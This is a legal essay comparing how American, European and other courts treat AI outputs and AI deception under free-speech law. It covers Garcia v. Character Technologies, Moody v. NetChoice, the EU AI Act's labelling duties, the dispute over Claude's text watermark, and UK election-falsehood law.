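The argument is strongest when a company has made a deliberate choice about a subject. If a state ordered chatbots to present both sides of the abortion debate, or to write racist jokes on request, it would override that choice, and the company could object much as a newspaper would. The argument is weaker against a law on false statements. Developers generally want accurate answers, so a polling date that a model invents does not express the company's editorial policy.

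### Protection through the listener

Volokh and his co-authors consider listeners' rights the strongest ground for protection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad only to people who asked for it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, although the sender was a foreign government. Similarly, people have a constitutional right to read Machiavelli even though dead authors have no constitutional rights. If a state barred models from criticizing the government or discussing climate change, users would lose access to arguments they might have found persuasive, whether or not anyone at the company had intended to make them.

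Salib accepts that listeners have rights but thinks those rights are weak when the speaker has none. He relies mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused to let a Belgian Marxist into the country to speak at Stanford. American professors said they had a right to hear him. The Court acknowledged their interest but upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate and genuine reason. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court let California bar journalists from face-to-face interviews with prisoners of their choice, again without applying strict scrutiny. Salib concludes that a similar justification should be enough to regulate AI outputs.

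Law professor Cass Sunstein replies that *Mandel* was really about immigration. Salib answers with a 1945 case, *Bridges v. Wixon*, in which the Court protected a foreign union organizer from deportation over his publications. He reasons that both cases involved immigration, so the difference must be that the organizer lived in the United States and had speech rights of his own. But the government also has more power to exclude foreigners than to deport residents, which could explain the results just as well. Courts defer to prison officials for similar reasons. *Lamont*, which the listeners won, is closer to the ordinary situation of someone reading at home. Salib treats it as a case about privacy, since the law made people identify themselves as readers of propaganda, but the Court did not explain its decision that way. Listeners probably have more protection than Salib allows.

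That protection would matter most against laws that keep information from adults. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, a paper for TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) gives the example of sweeping bans on expert advice from AI, which he thinks would fail strict scrutiny. He says the same about bans on AI companions for minors, though states have more room to restrict what children see.

A listener has a much weaker claim to false information. Someone who asks a chatbot when the polls close gains nothing from a wrong answer. Salib also argues that lawmakers needn't worry about discouraging a speaker that has no rights. However, users could still lose true information, because if a company faced a penalty for every false statement about an election, its safest response would be to make the model refuse all questions about elections. Users also ask for falsehoods on purpose, such as a parody or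 a short story, and nobody is deceived when they get one.

### Protection through the user

People also use models to write, which Volokh and his co-authors compare to making a recording. Several federal appeals courts protect the right to film police officers in public, because people need the footage to show it to others. On that reasoning, a state that restricts a writing tool also restricts what people write with it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favor strong controls on dangerous models but likewise expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, without recognizing the model as a separate speaker.

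Salib accepts that a user who reads a slogan from a chatbot and posts it has made it her own speech, and that models can be tools for speaking. But he would apply only intermediate scrutiny to rules about the tool, as courts do with limits on loudspeakers. He cites *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court upheld special zoning for adult cinemas because the city's aim was to prevent crime nearby, not to suppress the films.

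That comparison fits weapons better than deception. A recipe for nerve gas is dangerous regardless of what people think of its message, whereas a fake speech by a senator does harm because people believe what it says. A state would therefore find it hard to argue that a ban on generating such speeches had nothing to do with their content. The user's free speech claim is strongest against laws that restrict software for making images or voices of politicians, because those laws would prevent a satirist from creating anything to post.

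The claim to free speech protection weakens as the person contributes less to the output. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes an inventor who orders an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and lets it choose the targets, words and images. To decide such cases, the essay looks to copyright law, which requires a human author. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, would have courts examine evidence such as how much the prompts shaped the result and how much of the training data came from people. He thinks the outputs of current chatbots are still linked to people.

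### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal judge in Florida was the first to consider whether model outputs are protected speech. The case followed the death of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. He had become absorbed in conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to AI characters. According to the complaint, his last conversation was with a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She argued that they had released a dangerous product and marketed it to children.

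The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case in January 2025. They relied on a long line of rulings that rejected negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. They compared the app's characters to computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that Garcia wanted a court order that would fundamentally change how the chatbots worked, and that the company said this would violate its users' right to receive speech.

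Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case on May 21, 2025. She wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." They had to show that chatbots shared the features that made video games and other protected media expressive, not just that chatbots resembled those media. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage."

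The Free Speech Center reported that Conway did let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech." Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, found this part of the ruling odd because the defendants were not the listeners and it was unclear whether they claimed to be the publishers. The ruling is also awkward because the users' right to receive speech is of little use until a court decides that the chatbots' output is speech.

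Conway allowed several claims to proceed, including wrongful death and a violation of Florida's law against deceptive practices, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about ideas or expression in it. This distinction may prove the most useful part of the ruling. A missing age check is easy to classify as a design defect, but a character's encouraging reply is much harder to classify because the company's design produced it and the harm came from the words.

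Some news reports said Conway had ruled that chatbot output is not speech, but she had only declined to decide the question. Free-speech groups objected even to this narrower ruling. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal at such an early stage, so FIRE offered a brief supporting an immediate appeal. It argued that the ruling broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media.

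The case later settled, so it produced no trial record or final ruling on the question. In March, Lyons (2026) still treated the issue as unresolved in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, though he thinks many outputs are clearly protected. In April, Aswad (2026) described a lively disagreement among scholars in her article *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*.

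More lawsuits have followed, including one that Florida's attorney general filed in June 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging deceptive practices. Two senators have also introduced a bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The bill would give plaintiffs a clear right to sue, but Congress can't settle the constitutional question by calling a chatbot a product, just as Colorado couldn't in *Chiles* by calling talk therapy conduct.

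### *Moody v. NetChoice* and choices made by algorithm

AI companies' best support from the Supreme Court is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Kagan's majority opinion explained how the First Amendment applies to feeds such as Facebook's. She wrote that a platform makes "expressive choices" when it uses its own standards to decide what a feed displays and in what order, even though algorithms carry out those choices. She relied on a 1974 case in which the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized.

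Figueroa (2026), in *The Mutations of Machine Speech*, traces the idea to *Search King v. Google* (2003), in which a federal trial judge in Oklahoma treated Google's page rankings as protected opinions about websites.

The *Moody* majority did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion, wrote separately that it might matter if an algorithm simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like. She also considered a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let a large language model decide which posts those are. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights would then have made the expressive choice, and she left the question open. Justice Alito, in an opinion joined by Justices Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt and noted that even the people who build AI systems may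 not understand the systems' decisions. Four justices have therefore suggested that a decision could receive less First Amendment protection if it is handed to a machine.

Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that prediction and expression are so easy to separate. A newspaper editor who prints only what readers will enjoy has still made an editorial choice. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia similarly reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech. The court therefore concluded that Section 230's shield for users' posts did not cover the recommendations. A chatbot maker that claims its model's words as its own speech also risks losing Section 230 protection.

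*Moody* also concerned choices among posts that people had written, whereas a chatbot generates new text. A company's written rules for its model are comparable to a platform's moderation standards, so a refusal that follows from those rules should have a good claim to protection. An answer that nobody at the company foresaw is closer to Barrett's second example.

### What each answer would mean for rules on deception

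The table compares how four rules would probably fare. The middle column assumes courts accept Salib's low standard for listeners' rights. If they followed *Lamont* instead, the results would be closer to full protection.

| Rule | Outputs fully protected | Protected only through listeners | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on posting election deepfakes | Strict scrutiny | Strict scrutiny, because the person posting is a speaker | Strict scrutiny, for the same reason |
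| Ban on software that generates fake speeches by candidates | Strict scrutiny | Probably valid as to listeners, but users can object as speakers | Valid unless users can object as speakers |
| Penalty when a chatbot gives false voting instructions | Strict scrutiny, and probably proof of fault | Probably valid if evenhanded | Valid |
| Ban on chatbots criticizing state officials | Invalid | Probably invalid | Uncertain |

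Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, points out that even with full protection, AI companies could still be liable for outputs that fall outside the First Amendment, such as defamation. But a state would have to justify a rule against other false answers much as California had to justify AB 2839. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, believes that current doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, and sees that as a reason to rebuild the doctrine.

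The last row shows the danger of denying outputs all protection. The Supreme Court has held that a state may not discriminate by viewpoint even within a category of unprotected speech, such as fighting words, but it has never said whether the same limit applies to words that don't legally count as speech. Salib himself is unsure that a viewpoint-based rule on outputs would survive, and he advises lawmakers to regulate factual accuracy rather than opinion.

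The first row shows that the no-speech view would do little to help states stop election deepfakes, since people would keep their full speech rights in whatever they post. It would make more difference in private conversations with chatbots. Counterspeech also works worst there, because journalists and rival candidates can't correct a false answer that only one person has seen.

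## How the European Union weighs speech against rules on deception

European courts readily accept that a ban or a compulsory label interferes with free expression, and most of the argument is about whether the government had good enough reasons for it. Governments often win that argument, but not always. American courts rely more on classification, and settle much of a case about AI deception by asking whether the output is speech, whether the rule is content-based, and whether the falsehood fits an old exception to free speech protection.

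### Article 10 and the EU Charter

Two texts protect speech in the European Union. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including every EU member, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints from people who have exhausted the legal remedies in their own country. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and national governments when they carry out EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, has final authority to interpret the Charter.

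Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas. Its second paragraph states that this freedom "carries with it duties and responsibilities" and allows restrictions for listed purposes, such as preventing crime and protecting the reputation or rights of others. The First Amendment has no such paragraph. Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression in nearly the same words as Article 10, and Article 52 of the Charter sets the conditions for limiting it.

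A court that applies these articles works through four steps:

1. Does the measure interfere with expression? Fines, takedown orders and compulsory notices can all count.
2. Does it have a basis in law? The law must be clear enough for people to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what could get them into trouble.
3. Does it pursue a legitimate aim?
4. Is it proportionate? It must meet a "pressing social need," the government's reasons must be relevant and sufficient, and the penalty must not be excessive.

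The Charter adds that a limit may not destroy the essence of the right. At the fourth step, the Strasbourg court gives national authorities some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, but the margin is narrow for political speech. The court has protected ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" since *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). Since *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), it has also distinguished facts, which a government may ask a speaker to prove, from value judgments, which nobody can prove.

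The EU's ban on the Russian state broadcaster RT shows how much restriction these steps can allow. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU barred RT from broadcasting in its member states, and RT's French arm sued. The EU's General Court upheld the ban that July. It reasoned that the ban left the essence of the right to free expression intact because it was temporary and reversible, and that a milder measure, such as an on-screen warning, would not have worked as well. An American court would almost certainly have treated a similar order against a domestic broadcaster as an unlawful prior restraint.

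### False election statements and satire

Just before Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, Sergiy Salov, a lawyer who represented one of the candidates, handed out copies of a forged special issue of the parliament's newspaper. It reported that President Leonid Kuchma, who was running for re-election, was dead. A Ukrainian court convicted Salov of interfering with citizens' right to vote and gave him a suspended five-year prison sentence. He also lost his license to practice law.

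In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the Strasbourg court accepted that a state may want voters to have true information, but it found a violation of Article 10. Salov had only eight copies of a forged newspaper, which he had not produced. He doubted the story himself, and the Ukrainian courts had not proved that he meant to deceive anyone. The Strasbourg judges added that Article 10 does not forbid people to discuss or pass on information even if they strongly suspect it is untrue. Since a forged newspaper is a close print equivalent of a deepfake, the ruling should help many people who share a fake they did not make, though it offers much less to the person who made it.

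*Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019) concerned a Polish election law that gave judges 24 hours to rule on complaints about untrue campaign material. Zenon Brzeziński, a candidate in local elections, had published a booklet criticizing how officials ran his municipality. The judges ordered him to stop distributing it, publish a correction and an apology, and pay money to a charity. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that states need to fight false information about candidates. But it found that the Polish judges had treated his criticisms as lies too quickly, without properly separating facts from opinions. It also found that he had stayed within the limits of exaggeration acceptable in a campaign.

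So the European court did not object to fast election procedures as such, which differs from the Eighth Circuit's view of provisional orders in *Minnesota Voters Alliance*. In *Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021), the European court accepted a Polish order against a man who had published unsupported factual claims about a local candidate. In *Bradshaw and Others v. United Kingdom* (2025), a case about Russian interference in British elections, it also said that states should not stay passive when they have evidence of a threat to their democratic process, but it left Britain wide discretion over the response and found no violation.

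The ruling furthest from American law, *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), did not involve a lie. Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio, and the ban kept an animal-rights group's advertisement off the air. The Strasbourg court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The majority said that for a general rule of this kind, the central question was whether Parliament had struck a balance within its margin of appreciation, not whether it could have chosen something less restrictive. California lost *Kohls v. Bonta* mainly on the question of less restrictive alternatives.

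Satire gets stronger protection. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the Strasbourg court ruled by four votes to three that Austrian courts had violated freedom of expression by banning the display of a painting that put photographs of real people's faces, including a politician's, on painted naked bodies in sexual positions. It described satire as social commentary that works through "exaggeration and distortion of reality," and said that courts must examine any interference with it particularly carefully. But nobody could have mistaken the painting for a record of real events, so the case does not settle how courts should treat realistic satire. Satirists also sometimes lose, as in *Leroy v. France* (2008), where the court accepted a modest fine for a cartoon celebrating the September 11 attacks, published two days after them.

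### The duties in Article 50

The EU's main rules on AI deception are in Article 50 of its 2024 AI Act. Article 50 requires disclosure but bans no content. It divides the duties between providers, which develop AI systems or put their names on them, and deployers, which use them.

| Duty | Who must comply | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | It is obvious to a reasonably observant person |
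| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect them | Provider | The system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied |
| Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | Deployer | A lighter duty applies to evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works |
| Disclose that published text on a matter of public interest is AI-generated | Deployer | A human reviewed the text, and someone holds editorial responsibility for it |

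Deployers must also tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits. Most of the duties have exceptions for law enforcement. A company that violates Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The first duty requires only a limited kind of honesty. A customer-service chatbot must not let callers believe it is human, but nothing in Article 50 requires its answers to be true.

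The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than most American statutes do. Its definition covers AI-made images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so a realistic fake of a burning parliament qualifies even if nobody is in it. The definition applies whether the fake flatters or harms anyone, and whether or not an election is near. However, the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. Someone who makes a fake of a politician to amuse friends probably does not have to disclose that it is fake, but a campaign consultant who makes the same clip does.

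Satirists still have to disclose, but only in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. A film-maker could presumably do so in the credits. Hawaii's law required a large disclaimer throughout a video. The lighter European rule covers only works that are "evidently" satirical, so it is unclear whether it covers a parody that some viewers take seriously.

The exception for edited text is very wide. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, explains that the duty to disclose disappears when someone with ultimate legal responsibility for the publication has carried out a genuine, documented review. The reasoning is that readers can already hold that person to account. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by AI without a label. The exception greatly benefits press freedom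 by keeping regulators out of newsrooms, but a propaganda site with a named editor could also try to claim it.

### What applies now, and the code of practice

Most of Article 50 took effect on August 2, 2026. Since then, deployers have had to label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, and users must be told when they are interacting with an AI system, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data-protection authority, the IDPC.

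The EU postponed the duty to mark AI outputs for systems already on the market. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, reports that systems placed on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply, while newer systems had to do so from the start. The delay came in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which the EU published on July 24 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), nine days before the original deadline.

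Article 50 says little about how to mark content, and the details are in a code of practice that independent experts wrote in a process run by the European Commission's AI Office. One section covers providers' marks and the other deployers' labels for deepfakes and public-interest text. The final version came out on June 10, 2026, after drafts in December and March. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than the first draft in some respects but more detailed on technical requirements and label designs. According to Reed Smith, the code has since been found formally adequate.

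Under the code, providers use at least two layers of machine-readable marks, usually metadata (information attached to a file) and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law, providers must also keep testing their marks against new attacks and forbid users from deliberately removing them.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary by its own terms, but ignoring it is risky. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, Edwards (2026) expects regulators to take the code into account when they enforce the AI Act. She also notes that the Act requires marks to be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible," so a provider does not break the law merely because someone defeats its mark.

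### The dispute over Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would watermark the text its Claude models generate worldwide. Within days, this technical compliance measure led to a dispute about free expression.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, then uses a random number to pick one. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark replaces this random number with one calculated from a secret key and the few preceding words. If the model gives "grey" a probability of 60 percent and "overcast" 40 percent, it should still pick "grey" about 60 percent of the time across many sentences. Anyone with the key can check whether a long passage matches the choices the key would have produced. The method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, adds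 no hidden characters and carries no information about the user. It works poorly on short passages, and on facts and code, where the model has few words to choose between.

John Gruber, a technology writer, attacked the plan in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a tool that picks words for any reason other than the writer's needs corrupts the writing, even in a private chat. He described a system that favors words on a "green" list over words on a "red" list, and concluded that it must sometimes make the model pick a worse word.

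That conclusion fits some watermarks better than Anthropic's. A scheme that favors a green list shifts the odds. Anthropic's changes the source of the randomness, and an unmarked model would also have chosen between "grey" and "overcast" by chance. Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked responses and found no significant difference in how often users gave them a thumbs up or thumbs down. Gruber is right that nobody clicks thumbs down over a slightly inferior synonym, so this test could miss small losses in quality. Anthropic also cites a controlled study in which people compared answers side by side and saw no difference. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported that experts rejected the claim that watermarks degrade AI writing.

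Critics had a stronger argument about what people would infer from a watermark. Mike Masnick, who often writes against speech regulation, argued in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that a watermark reduces every use of AI to a yes or a no. He thinks fears about deepfakes have proved exaggerated and that hostile readers will use detectors to accuse people of cheating. CEPA, a think tank, gives the example of an analyst who spends a week on research and then asks a model to make the English sound natural. The model may choose every word of the final version, but a detector can't show who did the thinking.

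Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a mark does not prove that Claude was the original author, and that a missing mark does not prove that a human was. Text that Claude has lightly proofread will often contain too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected, while text that Claude has translated carries the mark throughout.

Marking assisted text also goes further than the Act requires, since Article 50 exempts standard editing. Edwards defends the company, arguing that the exemption still allows providers to mark such text. She also doubts that a provider could separate exempt text from other text at scale. She suggests that people whose reputations could not survive a Claude watermark should avoid using Claude.

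Anthropic said it marked text worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit the marks by region. Techdirt found that hard to believe, because websites often block visitors by country. But text generated outside the EU can easily be copied into it, and the AI Act can apply to companies outside the EU when people use a system's output inside it. A mark that depended on the user's location would therefore leave some legal risk. Americans who dislike the worldwide marks have no First Amendment claim against the EU or a private company that chooses to follow EU rules in the United States.

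Another worry is that signed metadata, the other layer of marking, could identify anonymous speakers. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) summarizes a report by WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports transparency rules. In a hypothetical example, a film-maker anonymously sends footage of a labor dispute to a press-freedom group. Her editing software uses C2PA, the industry standard for signed metadata, and by default attaches her name to every file she exports. She never finds the setting to turn this off. Anthropic says its own file credentials contain no identifying information, so this objection does not apply to Claude's marks. But the example shows how a government could add an identity requirement to an existing system, and a court applying the Charter should treat such a requirement as a much more serious interference.

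The marking duty may be easier to challenge as ineffective than as oppressive. A measure that does not help to achieve its aim fails the proportionality test, however mild it is. A student who wants to cheat can run marked text through a paraphrasing tool that adds no mark, and the developer Guillaume Meyer has released software that he says removes Claude's mark. Most readers also cannot check text for a mark. Anthropic offers the public a free tool for checking files, but it limits text detection to approved groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and the press. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early version of the technique in 2022, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detector. Even so, a European court would probably uphold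 the duty, because it does not stop anyone from speaking and the Act takes account of technical limits.

Edwards is more concerned about how platforms might use the marks. If moderation software began to treat a watermark, or a missing one, as a sign that a post was deceptive, a provenance rule would become a filter on lawful speech. She cites a 2026 British parliamentary briefing that found no major platform was filtering posts this way yet.

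### The Digital Services Act

The EU regulates the spread of deceptive content mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA). Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The risks include illegal content and harm to elections and civic debate, but also harm to freedom of expression. The law lists prominently marking deepfakes as one possible step. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

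The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how platforms deal with illegal content, but other EU and national laws define what is illegal. The DSA does not itself make false statements illegal. Critics argue that platforms facing large fines will remove lawful posts to be safe. In *Can't Run; Can't Hide* (Price, 2026), Lorcán Price, a lawyer for the campaign group ADF International, told a US House committee that the DSA was part of a project of worldwide online censorship.

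The EU's first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives little support to the charge that the law censors speech. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million because its paid blue checkmarks misled users about who was verified, and because it gave the public and researchers too little access to advertising records and other data. The decision did not require X to remove any posts. The Commission's investigations into election risks on TikTok and sexual deepfakes made with Grok on X come closer to regulating content, and the phrase "civic debate" is vague enough to worry anyone who expects officials to abuse it. In the United States, the DSA's risk assessments alone would be legally vulnerable, since the Ninth Circuit blocked a similar duty in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

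### Denmark's likeness bill

Denmark has proposed to treat a deepfake as a violation of the depicted person's rights. A government bill, published for consultation in July 2025, would amend the copyright act to prohibit sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance, voice or movements without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. People could demand that a platform remove an imitation and could seek compensation under the ordinary rules, but the bill would create no new crime.

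Unlike AB 2839, the Danish bill does not depend on an election or on harm to a candidate's prospects. It resembles the NO FAKES bill in Congress and has a similar exception for satire, parody and social criticism. The Danish exception, however, would not protect an imitation that was misinformation and posed a concrete, serious danger to other people's rights or interests. That limit would require some of the judgments about truth and harm that a property-like right seems to avoid. A politician could also use the right against an embarrassing but harmless fake, and a court would then have to weigh the politician's claim against Article 10.

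### Making models tell the truth about people

Europe has no general duty on AI models to be accurate, but two older bodies of law reach some false outputs.

The first is data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. Noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has used it against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong, and that OpenAI had said it could block the answer but not correct it. In March 2025 Noyb filed a much more serious complaint in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied falsely that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The answer also included true details, such as the name of his home town.

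GDPR complaints fit awkwardly with free expression. The accuracy rule was written for records such as credit files, and a person can invoke it without showing that anyone believed the error or was harmed by it. The regulation requires member states to make exemptions for journalism, art, literature and academic work, but a chatbot's answer to a private question does not fall neatly into any of these categories. Strict enforcement could also lead companies to stop their models from discussing named people, including people in power.

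German courts offer a faster route. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court issued an injunction against xAI after Grok stated that Campact, a campaign organization, received taxpayers' money. Campact says donations fund its work. The court treated the false statement as xAI's own because it appeared on Grok's account. In 2024 the regional court in Kiel ordered a business-information service to stop publishing a false report that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court held the service responsible even though software had generated the report without human involvement.

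An injunction of this kind covers one false factual claim and leaves the company free to say everything else, which makes it easy to justify under Article 10. It does little for someone harmed by a different false claim. Both routes also require that the output violate the rights of a person or organization. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for an election, the error is not about any person or organization, so neither route clearly applies.

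### AB 2839 under the European test

California's election deepfake law would reach the fourth step of the European test without much difficulty. It plainly interfered with expression. Its definition of deceptive content is close to the AI Act's definition of a deepfake. Protecting candidates' reputations and voters' ability to choose freely is a legitimate aim. The second step might cause some trouble, because people must be able to foresee how a law applies, and California's lawyer could not say whether this one covered Christopher Kohls's mock Harris ad. But the European Court of Human Rights accepts a fair amount of vagueness if courts can clear it up over time.

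Several points would help California at the fourth step. The law reached only malicious distribution, which avoids the main fault in Salov's conviction, and it threatened damages and takedown orders rather than prison. The state lost before Judge Mendez because it did not prove that public education or fact-checking would fail, and under *Animal Defenders* it would not have to. The law's focus on fakes that hurt candidates would count against it, but Strasbourg has no rule that invalidates nearly every viewpoint-based law.

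Other features would count against the law. It applied for months at a time, and any recipient of a fake could sue. Its rule for parody is probably the weakest part. A satirist had to add a prominent label or lose the exemption, whereas Article 50 accepts any suitable disclosure that does not spoil the work. The Strasbourg court also requires special care with satire.

The Strasbourg court usually judges what a government did to a particular person rather than the statute as a whole, so AB 2839 could have survived there even if Kohls had won. He had labeled his video as parody, and few viewers could have taken it for real. If California had penalized him because his label was too small, he would very likely have won. A consultant who, two days before the vote, released a realistic, unlabeled recording of a candidate confessing to bribery would very likely have lost, provided that the judge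 gave him a fair chance to answer.

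## How other countries treat AI deception

Courts well beyond Europe now use some form of proportionality to review limits on speech. But they work from different constitutional texts, and some cannot strike down laws.

| Country | Free-speech guarantee | What the text says about limits | What a court can do about a statute that goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Article 10 of the European Convention, through the Human Rights Act 1998 | Lists the permitted purposes | Read it narrowly or declare it incompatible with the Convention, but not strike it down |
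| Canada | Section 2(b) of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms | Allows reasonable limits that the government can justify in a free and democratic society | Strike it down, though a legislature can override section 2(b) for five years at a time |
| South Korea | Article 21 of the constitution | Forbids censorship, but says speech must not violate other people's honor or rights | Strike it down |
| Brazil | Articles 5 and 220 of the constitution | Forbids political censorship, but also forbids anonymity and guarantees a right of reply | Strike it down |
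| India | Article 19 of the constitution | Allows reasonable restrictions on eight listed grounds, and falsity is not one of them | Strike it down |
| China | Article 35 of the constitution | Forbids citizens to harm the interests of the state or society when they use their rights | Nothing |

### United Kingdom

Britain has no law specifically on political deepfakes, but someone who makes one might break either of two more general laws, one recent and one Victorian.

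The United Kingdom's false communications offence took effect on January 31, 2024. *New communications offences enacted by the Online Safety Act 2023* (Antoniou, 2024) describes it as aimed partly at internet trolls. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, prosecutors must prove that the sender knew the information was false and intended it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to people likely to see it. The sender must also have had no reasonable excuse. Recognised news publishers cannot commit the offence.

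These elements resemble the limits that Justice Breyer wanted in *Alvarez*, but they are poorly suited to election lies. A person who fakes a candidate's withdrawal wants to change votes, and a lost vote is not obviously a psychological or physical harm. In October 2025 a fake video claimed that the Conservative MP George Freeman was defecting to Reform UK. He reported it to the police, who said it did not meet the legal test for a crime (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*).

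The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that prosecutors chose some of their first test cases from the disinformation that spread during the riots of August 2024. One man in Derby went to prison for three months for pretending on a TikTok livestream to be running from rioters. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, cites official figures showing 292 people charged with communications offences under the Act. Only 23 of the prosecutions were for false messages, and most of the others were for threats. The legal scholar Higson-Bliss argues that the new offences repeat many of the faults of the ones they replaced.

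Section 106 of the *Representation of the People Act 1983*, a British law first enacted in 1895, forbids false statements of fact about a candidate's "personal character or conduct" made before or during an election to affect the result. A speaker who gets a fact wrong must show that he believed it on reasonable grounds. In the United States, a candidate who sues for defamation must instead prove that the speaker was at fault.

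Section 106 also lets a judge grant an injunction before the vote. English courts normally refuse to block a story that the publisher intends to prove true, and Local Government Lawyer says Parliament created the section to protect candidates whom that rule left unprotected.

Penalties for false statements about election candidates vary widely in the UK. A journalist who falsely claimed online that a candidate was gay paid a £250 fine in 1998, according to Press Gazette's *The law, the election and thumping voters* (2001). Phil Woolas, a former minister who had won his seat by 103 votes, lost it in 2010 because his leaflets falsely linked his opponent to violent extremists. The High Court upheld that outcome but quashed one of the three findings against him because the statement concerned his opponent's politics rather than his personal conduct.

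The same distinction decided a case in Hartlepool, where Robert Buchan missed a council seat by ten votes (Judge Kramer, 2022). The winner's leaflet had included a false statement about him. She kept her seat because the judge classed the statement as political, according to *False statements about politics will not void an election*, an account by her solicitors, Edwards Duthie Shamash.

Section 106 would very probably cover a deepfake of a candidate confessing to bribery, but probably not one of the same candidate pulling out of the race or endorsing an opponent, although the latter kind could change more votes.

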